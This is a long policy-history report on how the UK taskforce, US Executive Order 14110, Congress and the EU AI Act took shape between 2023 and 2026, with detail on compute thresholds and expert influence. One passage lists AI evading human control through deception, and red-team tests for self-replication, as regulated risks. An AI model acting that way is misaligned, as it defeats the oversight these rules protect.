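Complaints about the taskforce's outlook began well before the summit. On 14 September POLITICO published an article headlined "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans". In October The Citizens (2023), a campaign group, claimed that the taskforce was "riddled with conflicts of interest" and included several effective altruists. Byline Times (2023) published the group's findings. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, credited Sunak with trying to lead but also reported criticism of a narrow guest list and a "doom-laden" agenda.

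The charge of financial interest is the weaker of the two. Hogarth told the Lords that he and the department's top official, Sarah Munby, had gone through all his investments, and that he had sold holdings that conflicted with the role, at some cost to himself. The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, advised him to have the details published, and he welcomed the scrutiny. The charge about outlook is harder to dismiss, because a board with two AI researchers known for worrying about extreme risks, three security officials and no representative of civil society was likely to see AI as a security problem.

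Baroness Harding observed that the board had no ethicist, and that Mary Warnock, who led the inquiry behind Britain's law on human embryos, had been a philosopher rather than a biologist. Hogarth asked for patience and said more members would follow. He pointed to Stokes-Lampard as someone who knew how patients were using ChatGPT, and called the priority given to security "a sequencing challenge". By the end of October he had recruited Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in AI's social harms who had led Twitter's work on machine learning ethics. The criticism may have had some effect, although the board was unchanged.

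Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a British company that releases its models openly, raised a different objection. He welcomed the taskforce but told the same hearing that the government was concentrating on models from "two, three or maybe four companies" in the San Francisco Bay Area. He wanted it to support the smaller, open models that most businesses would use, as France did. Stability AI would have benefited from that support, but he was right about the government's focus. Only nine companies joined the testing agreement, and one of them, the French start-up Mistral, was there partly to speak for open models.

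The organisers disagreed with how critics had divided the debate. Clifford rejected the distinction between long-term and short-term risks, since models due for release within a year were not a distant problem. Mian said the supposed conflict between civil society groups and people worried about extinction had been "massively oversold", and that the department had published a list of the groups that attended. Clifford also cited the demonstration about social class in response to reports that the summit had left out bias.

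Those replies address the summit better than they address the rest of British policy. Mian told MPs that regulators would handle present harms under the white paper. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked about one existing measure, a standard for public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use. It was voluntary and had produced six reports in more than a year, and the white paper did not mention it. Ministers had given the taskforce £100 million and a direct line to Downing Street, but nobody working on biased algorithms had comparable funding or access.

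Suspicion of company influence continued after Sunak left office. In 2025 he became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic, one of the three companies he had met in May 2023. *Business Appointment Application* (2025), by ACOBA, the committee that then advised on former ministers' jobs, considered the risks of the appointment. Taking the job two years later is not evidence that Anthropic shaped the policy, and Sunak said he would give his pay to charity, but it makes his reliance on company heads look worse.

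Clark's committee had called in August for a tightly focused AI bill. The King's Speech of 7 November, which set out the government's legislation for the year, did not include one. At a hearing the next day, Mian defended the omission, saying the department had seen no evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed. Earlier in the hearing, Clark had suggested to him that Britain was "very much behind" the United States in regulating present uses of AI. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI nine days before the hearing.

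## US Executive Order 14110: whose proposals became policy

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. In Brookings' *One year later how has the White House AI Executive Order delivered*, Cameron Kerry calls it the longest executive order in history. It gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks, on subjects from tenant screening to visas for scientists, and most of these bound only the government. The main duties for private companies came from section 4, on safety and security. Senator Cruz later claimed that the order contained every recommendation a RAND researcher had made to Congress six weeks earlier.

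### What section 4 required of companies

An executive order can only use powers that Congress has already given the president, and Biden's staff relied on two old laws. One was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which is best known for letting presidents make factories fill military orders first but also lets the government demand information from industry. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown that it intended to.

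The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is very good, or could easily be modified to become very good, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws for cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. AI safety researchers had long worried about the last of these. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests.

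Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected the training process and the weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had written guidance on testing, they had to include the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons, software flaws, influencing events and self-replication, so a company that had run no such tests had no results to report.

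Anyone who owned a large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. The Commerce Department was supposed to decide which models and clusters had to be reported. Until it did, the order set the thresholds: 10^26 operations for training a model, 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, and 10^20 operations a second for a cluster in a single data centre.

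The rules for reporting foreign cloud customers rested on the second law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents use against foreign threats. Biden told the department to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that might help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to do the same and check their customers' names, payment details and internet addresses. American customers would not be covered. In a message to Congress, the White House justified the rules by citing the continuing national emergency over malicious cyber activity, which President Obama declared in 2015.

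The provisions on gene synthesis dealt with companies that make DNA to order. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had 180 days to write a framework that would "encourage" these suppliers to screen sequences and buyers. Agencies that fund life-science research would then require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework, though privately funded laboratories could still buy from any supplier.

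### How large the limits were

The 10^26 figure is the total number of calculations in a training run, and the 10^20 figure is the number a cluster could do each second if every chip ran at its theoretical maximum. At that speed, the run would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Chips spend much of a real run waiting for data from one another, so 40% use is a more realistic assumption, and the run would then take about 29 days.

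Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip in 2023, does about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A cluster at the order's limit would need about 100,000 H100s, which would cost $3 billion at roughly $30,000 each. In testimony to Congress, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott had suggested a lower limit of 10,000 advanced chips.

| Cluster | Operations per second | Time to reach 10^26 at full use | At 40% use |
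|---|---|---|---|
| The order's limit, about 100,000 chips | 10^20 | 11.6 days | 29 days |
| Alstott's example, 10,000 chips | 10^19 | 116 days | 289 days |

In under five months, a developer with 20,000 chips could therefore train a model large enough to require reporting, without reporting the cluster. The government would still hear about the model from the developer, but it would lose an independent way to check that report.

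The chip count also depends on the length of the numbers being processed, which the order didn't specify. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so 50,000 chips would reach the limit if officials counted 8-bit operations. The same administration's 2022 export controls had avoided this problem by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers, but the order counted every operation equally.

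By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2 x 10^25 operations, a fifth of the order's general reporting threshold. Probably no model on the market when Biden signed the order was large enough to require a report, and similar estimates suggest the first public models passed the threshold in early 2025. The order was aimed at the next generation of models, so it covered companies' plans as well as their products. The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, and a cluster of 100,000 chips could pass it in less than 17 minutes.

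### Alstott's six recommendations

Before joining RAND, Alstott, a scientist, managed research at IARPA and then held technology posts at OSTP and the National Security Council. He testified to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, 41 days before Biden signed the order. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) listed six things the government could do. In a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee published a year later, Cruz claimed that the order "captures all six".

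| What Alstott recommended | What the order did | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with over 10,000 advanced chips report them, secure them, and check who is running very large computations | Owners report clusters above 10^20 operations a second; no security standard; proposed checks on foreign cloud customers only | Partly |
| Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, and the operators of their hardware, follow security procedures against theft | Developers above the same limit describe whatever protections they have | Reporting only |
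| Independent assessors review these models before, during and after training, with power to hold back unsafe ones | Developers report the results of their own tests | No |
| A safe harbour lets companies and government share safety problems and solve them | Nothing for AI developers; a reporting programme for AI errors in health care | No |
| Sellers of synthetic genes, and of machines that make them, know who their customers are | A framework encourages customer screening; federally funded researchers must use suppliers that follow it | Partly |
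| Suppliers screen all genetic material over a set length, such as 50 base pairs | The same framework, with criteria for dangerous sequences but no set length | Partly |

Cruz was right that the two documents cover much of the same ground, but his claim fails on independent review, the recommendation that would have mattered most to AI companies. Alstott compared this review to the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of rocket launches. When Senator Maggie Hassan asked him how to reduce the risk of misuse, he said the government could give a model "a green light or a red light", according to *Advanced Technology* (2023), the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's record of the hearing. The order gave nobody in the Biden administration the power to block a model. Its closest provision asked the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating models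 that could help someone build weapons, possibly including compulsory safety tests.

The order's security requirements were also weaker than Alstott had proposed. A company that protected its model weights poorly could comply by describing that protection accurately. The order did take a step towards compulsory rules for one group outside government, the operators of power grids, pipelines and other critical infrastructure. It told officials to write AI safety guidelines for these operators and then take steps to make appropriate parts mandatory. The guidelines concerned how the operators used AI and placed no duty on the companies that built the models.

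The order does not include the safe harbour, except arguably in health care. It created a programme that works with patient safety organisations to collect reports of clinical errors caused by AI. Hospitals can report mistakes to these organisations under a 2005 law that keeps most of what they disclose out of court. This is a good model of what Alstott wanted, but it did not protect an AI laboratory that had discovered a dangerous flaw and was afraid of being sued.

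The pattern follows from the Defense Production Act, which gave Biden a clear way to demand information but a much more doubtful basis for deciding which software a company could release. White House officials acknowledged that regulation had to come from Congress (Texas Public Radio, 2023). Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, had already told Alstott and the other witnesses that he understood about half of what they recommended. He thought it unreasonable to expect senators to work out the details and draft a bill.

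Alstott also made a claim in his testimony that was stronger than his evidence. He told the senators that existing AI models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks that would cause pandemics". A few minutes later he explained that RAND was still running an experiment to measure this effect by comparing teams that planned an attack with and without AI. RAND published the results in January 2024 and found no statistically significant difference between the plans. Dewey Murdick, the director of CSET, had told the same hearing that the information barrier was already very low and that other measures, such as DNA screening, probably deserved higher priority. Alstott was also warning about future models, so the experiment did not refute his case for safeguards. But Murdick was more careful about the danger of current models, which officials relied on people like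 Alstott to explain.

### Did RAND write section 4?

Most of the public evidence about RAND's role comes from a December 2023 Politico article, which Cruz's letter summarises. Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Matheny had acknowledged days before the signing that RAND had helped with the drafting.

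The two accounts are closer than Cruz suggests. In both, RAND proposed content for the order, and an initial recommendation can take the form of draft text. Neither account shows how much of that content survived. Cruz opposed the order and was trying to show that outsiders had written it, but RAND never denied taking part, so it is reasonable to conclude that its staff had a real influence on section 4.

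The testimony probably had very little effect. The White House had announced on 21 July 2023, two months before the hearing, that it was developing an executive order. In August, OSTP director Arati Prabhakar promised that new safeguards would come "fast" in a Fortune interview, *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be* (2023). An order with more than a hundred tasks for dozens of agencies takes months to negotiate, so much of it must have existed in draft by the time Alstott spoke. He may have been describing in public what he had already sent the White House in private. The testimony is therefore better evidence of what RAND was advising than of when the White House accepted the advice.

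With the July announcement, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, voluntarily committed to let outsiders test their models, protect unreleased weights, and share information about risks with one another and with governments. Three of Alstott's six subjects were therefore on the White House's agenda before he testified. *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) describes the order as building on these commitments.

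Overlap is also weak evidence because a senator could have made a similar comparison to argue that Gregory Allen or Murdick, two of the three witnesses that afternoon, had dictated the policy. Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), complained that the government had far too few people who understood AI, and the order has a long section on recruiting them. Murdick supported DNA screening, which is also in the order.

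The best clue to a common source is the number 10^26, which appears in both documents, but it was already in print. Alstott included it in his written statement, though when he spoke he described the limit only as several times larger than any existing system. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023 by Markus Anderljung of GovAI and 23 co-authors, had offered 10^26 operations as an example of a simple limit for identifying potentially dangerous models. The co-authors included Miles Brundage, who wrote the 2017 career guide and was by then at OpenAI; Jade Leung, who joined the British taskforce that October; and Yonadav Shavit, who had proposed in March that governments monitor AI chips to check whether companies were obeying rules on large training runs. Alstott's testimony also built on an earlier one by Matheny. The number is also an obvious choice for anyone who wants a round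 figure just above the computation used to train GPT-4.

So the wider community that the preparation strategy had built, rather than one man at RAND, has a strong claim to credit for the limit. Several of its members had settled on training compute as a measure, worked out where to set the threshold, and published their reasoning before officials needed a figure. They did most of it in the eight months after ChatGPT's release, which supports Dafoe's view that competent people can turn general knowledge into a proposal once they know the situation. Gene synthesis screening fits Kingdon's account better, because the US health department had issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and biosecurity specialists had spent 13 years trying to strengthen it.

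### The officials in charge

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff for policy, led the work on both the July commitments and the order, according to Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*. He then chaired the White House AI Council, which the order created to supervise the agencies. Reed had been President Clinton's chief domestic policy adviser and Biden's chief of staff when Biden was vice president. Biden told Reed's superior, White House chief of staff Jeff Zients, to move faster than the normal government pace. Prabhakar, an engineer, had led the Pentagon's advanced research agency and worked as a venture capitalist.

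Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI by the day of the signing, was the only senior figure whose career had gone through the institutions Open Philanthropy funded. As in Britain, the leader's trusted generalists decided to act, and a specialist close to them knew the options. But Buchanan had joined the government more than a year before ChatGPT was released, whereas most of the British taskforce's researchers arrived after Sunak had announced his summit. His presence is good evidence for preparing people early.

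By 2023, Biden needed little persuading. That March, Prabhakar had brought a laptop into the Oval Office to show him what AI could do. *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (Levy, 2024) attributes the whole push for regulation to the shock of ChatGPT. Good Morning America's *Obama helped President Biden draft AI executive order* reported that Barack Obama discussed AI with Biden over lunch in June and consulted company heads, researchers and campaigners on the administration's behalf. Biden's cabinet discussed AI at two meetings, and so did his science advisers. Reed told Boak and O'Brien that the president had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software clone a voice from three seconds of speech. At Camp David, Biden and Reed also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine.

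The fake images and voices directly affected policy. Biden made labelling AI-generated content a priority, and the order gave the Commerce Department several tasks on watermarking and tracing the origin of pictures and recordings. Alstott had not recommended any such measures.

Biden would therefore likely have signed an order on AI in 2023 without RAND, CSET or Open Philanthropy. It would probably also have called for safety test results, since companies had promised in July to carry out tests. The network seems to have made the order more precise. Without the network, the order might have referred vaguely to "advanced" models, a term that is hard to enforce, and might have left out computing clusters and DNA suppliers, which few people outside the field considered part of AI policy.

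### The Blueprint and the civil rights provisions

RAND's critics and defenders both focused on section 4, but other experts had also prepared. Their influence is easier to prove because the order cites their work. Section 10 required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies, to set minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. It listed practices "derived from" the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and NIST's January 2023 guide to managing AI risk.

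The nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022, has five principles: automated systems should be safe and effective, they should not discriminate, they should protect privacy, people should know when one is being used to judge them, and people should be able to reach a human instead. The order's list of practices for federal agencies follows these closely. Agencies would consult the public, check the quality of their data, reduce discriminatory effects, tell people that they were using AI, keep monitoring it, and offer human review and a remedy to anyone it had harmed. The order covers privacy in a separate section.

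Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who ran OSTP for part of 2022, led the work on the Blueprint. She and her predecessor, Eric Lander, had called for a bill of rights for AI in October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Venkatasubramanian and another computer scientist, Sorelle Friedler, helped write the Blueprint. In 2015 the two had published, with three colleagues, a method for testing whether an algorithm has a "disparate impact", the legal term for the effect of a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Eight years later the order directed agencies to assess and mitigate disparate impacts.

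These people had done what the preparation strategy describes, though their worries were different. They had built expertise in a field that hardly existed, gained credibility through research, entered government before the public was interested, and had a finished text ready when the president wanted one. In a December 2024 interview with Allen, Buchanan gave Nelson's team much of the credit, describing the executive order as "taking a lot of what's in the vision and making it more concrete" (CSIS, *International AI Policy*, 2024). He also said that the order contained some national security but "not a ton", though section 4 alone might suggest otherwise.

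Labour and civil rights groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, also helped by pressing the White House to deal with harms that were already happening. Biden met campaigners in San Francisco in June and let the meeting run over. The order has separate sections on workers, civil rights and consumers. In Popular Science's *Here's what to know about President Biden's sweeping AI executive order*, Buchanan defended this breadth by comparing AI policy to a decathlon, in which competitors can't choose their events.

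For private companies, though, these sections were mostly advice. The order directed the Labor Department to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in hiring, and the housing department to explain how existing law applied to software that screens tenants. It only "encouraged" independent regulators, such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to consider using their powers. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, told NPR that the order gave everyday risks too little attention and contained no specific mandate to enforce the law against discriminatory hiring software. Venkatasubramanian considered the use of AI by police and border agencies one of the hardest problems in the federal government. On criminal justice, the order mainly called for a report from the attorney general within a year.

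Ajunwa is right about enforcement, but the order was also lenient toward the developers of frontier models. It used strong wording for both groups' proposals where the president already had authority, and weak wording where he needed Congress. For the Blueprint's proposals, that authority covered the whole federal government, which is a large user of AI in benefits, policing and health care. For the proposals from Alstott and his colleagues, it allowed the president to ask developers questions.

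### What agencies completed

The order's 90-day deadlines fell in late January 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said that Reed was convening the AI Council to hear what agencies had finished. By the order's first anniversary, agencies had completed all of the more than one hundred tasks due that year on schedule, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's Landmark Executive* (2024).

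In 2020, under the first Trump administration, OMB told agencies to list the laws that allowed them to regulate AI. Almost every agency except the health department failed to comply properly, according to the Center for American Progress' *The White House Chapter*. Biden's order, by contrast, had deadlines and closer supervision from the White House. Researchers at Stanford's HAI and RegLab tracked each requirement separately, recording what the White House reported, what the responsible agency reported and what an outsider could verify. Outside verification is important for section 4 because companies' reports to the Commerce Department were confidential.

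The Commerce Department used the Defense Production Act to collect reports from developers on their plans to train powerful models, the large clusters they owned and the results of their red-team tests. The White House did not publish the reports or name the models in them, so the public cannot judge whether officials learned anything the companies had not already disclosed. The Energy Department built and used tools to test whether models could help with nuclear weapons. NIST published its guidance on managing the risks of generative AI and of dual-use models. The order also led to a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024, which gave the new US AI Safety Institute a central role in testing models.

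OSTP finished its framework for DNA suppliers, and federally funded researchers were to start following it in 2025. It initially covered sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, and this minimum was due to drop to 50 in October 2026. Alstott had proposed 50, but the health department had used the same figure in guidance issued earlier in October 2023, so here too he was probably repeating a view specialists already shared.

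The most forceful result came from the Blueprint's side. In March 2024, OMB memorandum M-24-10 made the minimum practices compulsory for federal agencies. An agency that could not meet them by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the system unless it obtained an extension or a waiver. The government thus had, for its own software only, the red light that Alstott wanted for frontier models. A second memorandum, in the autumn, set similar safeguards for the AI that agencies buy. The health department and the financial regulators also used powers from older laws to complete binding rules against discrimination by medical software and by algorithms that value homes.

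Agencies hired more than 250 AI specialists in the first year. This hiring was the part of the order closest to the preparation strategy, and it partly eased the shortage Allen had complained about.

Even if agencies completed every task, as claimed, a completed task did not necessarily change what any company had to do. Biden had told the Commerce Department to "propose" regulations on foreign cloud customers, so the task was complete when the department published a draft in January 2024. In September 2024 it proposed a rule that would have made developers report every quarter. It had finalized neither rule by 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order, according to a note in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

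## Congress and the European Union: two legislatures in the same window

Biden based his order on laws from 1950 and 1977 because Congress had passed nothing on frontier AI. EU lawmakers had been working on an AI bill since April 2021. On 11 May 2023, two committees of the European Parliament voted to add duties for foundation models to that bill. Five days later, a US Senate subcommittee asked Sam Altman of OpenAI what an American law should contain. The EU finished its law in 2024, but Congress still had not passed one in December 2026.

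### Licensing in the Senate

Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, opened the May hearing with a recording in which software imitated his voice and read remarks written by ChatGPT. Altman asked for an agency to license the most capable models, with the power to withdraw licences. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry, also wanted an agency, but Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI. In July Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the same subcommittee that within two or three years AI might help many more people build biological weapons.

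A licensing proposal had reached congressional offices before Altman brought up the idea. Alstott said in April that he had shared the private draft with about 40 staffers. The draft aimed to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Jason Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank that received Open Philanthropy money, also argued for it.

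On 8 September Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a framework, a short outline with no legal text. Under its first item, an independent body would license and audit companies that built advanced general-purpose models. People harmed by AI could sue, and developers would have to disclose more about their systems.

Nobody has shown where the senators got the idea of licensing AI. They had heard it from Altman in public, and their staff may have had Alstott's draft. Blumenthal's office also had a Horizon fellow who had come directly from OpenAI. His spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on licensing, and insisted that the senator made his own decisions. Governments already license drugs and aircraft, so he could also have thought of it without them.

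Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were too slow, so he held nine closed AI Insight Forums between 13 September and 6 December. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Altman came to the first, along with union leaders, civil rights advocates and researchers such as Deborah Raji. When Schumer asked whether government needed to play a role, everyone raised a hand, but that did not mean they agreed on what the government should do.

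The preparation strategy had put people close to these discussions. Schumer's three main partners on AI, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity, and photographs show at least two fellows inside the first forum. Other fellows worked for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees. But Young's office said its fellow was mostly helping him with a biotechnology commission, and the Commerce Committee's fellow, whom it later hired permanently, worked largely on carrying out the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Counting fellows in important offices therefore overstates how many people were writing AI law.

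### Why no frontier statute passed

By the end of 2024 Congress had placed no safety duty on developers of frontier models. Most of the AI measures it passed were in the annual defence acts. The act signed in December 2023 directed the Pentagon to pay outsiders for finding flaws in the foundation models it used, and to run a prize competition for detecting and watermarking AI-generated content. In the next year's act, Congress stated that AI should not weaken human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

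Schumer's group published a roadmap in May 2024 that called for $32 billion a year in non-military AI spending and left regulation to the committees. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill to give the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law, but the full Senate never voted on it.

Divided control, the most obvious explanation, made an AI law harder to pass but did not rule one out. Republicans ran the House, which spent three weeks of October 2023 without a speaker. Democrats had 51 votes in the Senate, nine short of the 60 needed to end debate. But in April 2024 the same Congress passed a law forcing the Chinese owner of TikTok to sell the app or face a ban, seven weeks after its sponsors introduced it. The sponsors had a finished text, prepared with help from the Justice Department, and a national security argument that both parties accepted.

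Industry opposition is harder to measure, because companies had little to oppose. More than 450 organisations lobbied on AI in 2023, up from 158 the year before, but they wanted different things. OpenAI and Microsoft publicly supported licensing, while IBM and Anthropic's Jack Clark did not. California's SB 1047 gives a better idea of how companies would have responded to a real bill. The bill, which the state legislature passed in 2024, would have required safety plans for very large models. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several venture capital firms fought it. Eight of the state's Democrats in Congress asked the governor to veto it, and he did.

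Experts also disagreed about which dangers mattered most and about licensing. Senators could hear Raji argue that licensing would protect the leading companies and Matheny argue that the country needed it. These disagreements probably delayed the drafting, although Congress passes most laws despite disagreement among experts.

The dates best support the last explanation, that nobody had a bill ready. Blumenthal and Hawley never turned their licensing framework into a bill in that Congress. In April 2024 Mitt Romney and three colleagues proposed federal oversight of the hardware, development and deployment of frontier models. Sen. Jack Reed's office, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, called it the first congressional framework to deal only with extreme risks. The senators introduced a bill that December, two years after ChatGPT's release and about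 two weeks before every pending bill expired and Romney retired. The bill, published by the U.S. Congress, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office with authority over frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing.

A finished bill would have given Congress a text to vote on, though it might still have failed. A House committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2 in 2022, and it died without a vote in the full House. The network had given Congress staff, witnesses, and one unfinished draft that opponents could not read. Kingdon had warned about this situation, and the commenter on Flynn's 2017 post had expected it.

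### A European bill already under way

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by its use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, and put strict duties on "high-risk" uses, including hiring, credit and medical devices. A model with many different uses did not fit this scheme.

From late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release, the governments chairing negotiations in the Council, where member states meet, drafted language on general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, lobbied to have the AI Act cover these systems. On 6 December 2022 ministers agreed a position that would extend some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems and leave the details to the Commission. ChatGPT had been released only six days earlier, too late to have prompted that text.

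It does help explain how much further the Parliament went. Its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei of Italy and Dragoş Tudorache of Romania, added separate duties for foundation models. Developers would have to assess and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, and register their models. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. The Parliament approved its position by 499 votes to 28 in June 2023.

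Executives from more than 150 European companies responded that the rules would damage Europe's competitiveness. OpenAI had already lobbied officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk. The more serious threat to the rules came in November, when France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties on models with codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first. The French start-up Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha hoped to compete with American companies. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it.

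Supporters of binding rules included AI researchers, civil society groups and a federation of small technology firms. The small firms supported them because, if the law regulated only uses, a company that built a hiring tool on someone else's model would be responsible for risks that only the model's developer could examine.

On the night of 8 December 2023, negotiators agreed on two levels of duties for developers of general-purpose models. All developers must document their models, give information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of the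 company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### How 10^25 got into the law

The Parliament's June text had no compute threshold. In October, Spain, which chaired the Council's side of the talks in the second half of 2023, proposed stricter treatment for the most capable models, which then had to be defined. The final Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

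The negotiators met in private, and it is unclear who chose the European threshold of 10^25. They had an American precedent, since Biden had set his reporting threshold at 10^26 less than six weeks earlier. An outside estimate put GPT-4's training compute well below the American threshold but at twice the European one. The Commission said its threshold covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, so the European duties would apply to models already on sale. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% utilization would pass 10^25 in about 29 days.

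Training compute is a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same number of operations. The Act allows for this by letting a developer argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and by letting the Commission designate a smaller model as risky or change the threshold without a new law.

Researchers in the preparation network had helped make training compute a familiar way to identify frontier models, and the systemic-risk duties resemble what they had recommended that summer. They can reasonably claim some credit for the upper level of rules. The rest would very likely have happened without them, because after ChatGPT the Parliament was not going to pass an AI law that ignored chatbots, and copyright holders and small firms had their own reasons to want rules for model developers.

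The planners had sent most of their people to Washington. 80,000 Hours talked about hundreds of careers in and around the US government, and nobody ran a comparable programme for Brussels. Yet the European Union passed the statute. This counts against the idea that holding back proposals does little harm, but the two systems also differ in ways unrelated to AI. The Commission had proposed its own bill, France and Germany could not block it alone, and the European elections of June 2024 created a deadline. Europe also already had a general privacy law, while Congress had failed for years to pass one. If American researchers had drafted a model bill in 2019, Congress might have had a bill to vote on, but the European Union would probably still have finished first.

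### The rules for European models by late 2026

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties on general-purpose models began a year later. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce these duties, including by fines, from 2 August 2026.

The Act gives little detail on how to carry out a proper evaluation or risk assessment. The Commission left that to a voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they are complying. The prepared experts had a much larger part in this code. The Commission appointed independent academics and researchers to draft it, with comments from about a thousand participants. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on reducing systemic risks, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had joined the British technology department in April 2023, was one of his vice-chairs. Markus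 Anderljung of GovAI, the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal governance.

The Commission published the code in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Here the law gave the experts work, though the planners had imagined them helping to create it. The case fits Dafoe's account well. Nobody could have written the code in 2019, but people who had spent years on the subject could write it in under a year once they had a legal text to interpret.

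Pressure to weaken the Act has mostly concerned parts other than the duties on general-purpose models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules. The rules for uses such as hiring could move from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to as late as August 2028. The Commission did not propose delaying the general-purpose duties or raising the 10^25 threshold. Although those duties were added late, they have so far had a smoother start than the high-risk rules, which officials began drafting before 2021.

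### Congress tries again in 2026

Hawley and Blumenthal, who had proposed a new licensing body in 2023, followed up in autumn 2025 with a bill for a testing programme inside the existing Energy Department. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models for testing before release, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported.

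The next attempt came from the House in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. Obernolte has a master's degree in AI and had co-chaired the House's AI task force in 2024. The draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that one section reused the text of the old Senate bill on the safety institute to give the institute's successor, CAISI, a basis in law.

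Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan turned the Commerce Department parts into the FRONTIER Act. They had narrowed the override of state law and strengthened the audits in response to comments. Capitol Releases quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calling the result "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. One of them, Scott Peters, was among the California Democrats who had asked for SB 1047 to be vetoed.

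The July bill kept Biden's 10^26 operations as the definition of a frontier model, but used money to decide who had the heavier duties. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three levels, each adding to the one below:

| Developer | Test, over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
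| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit |
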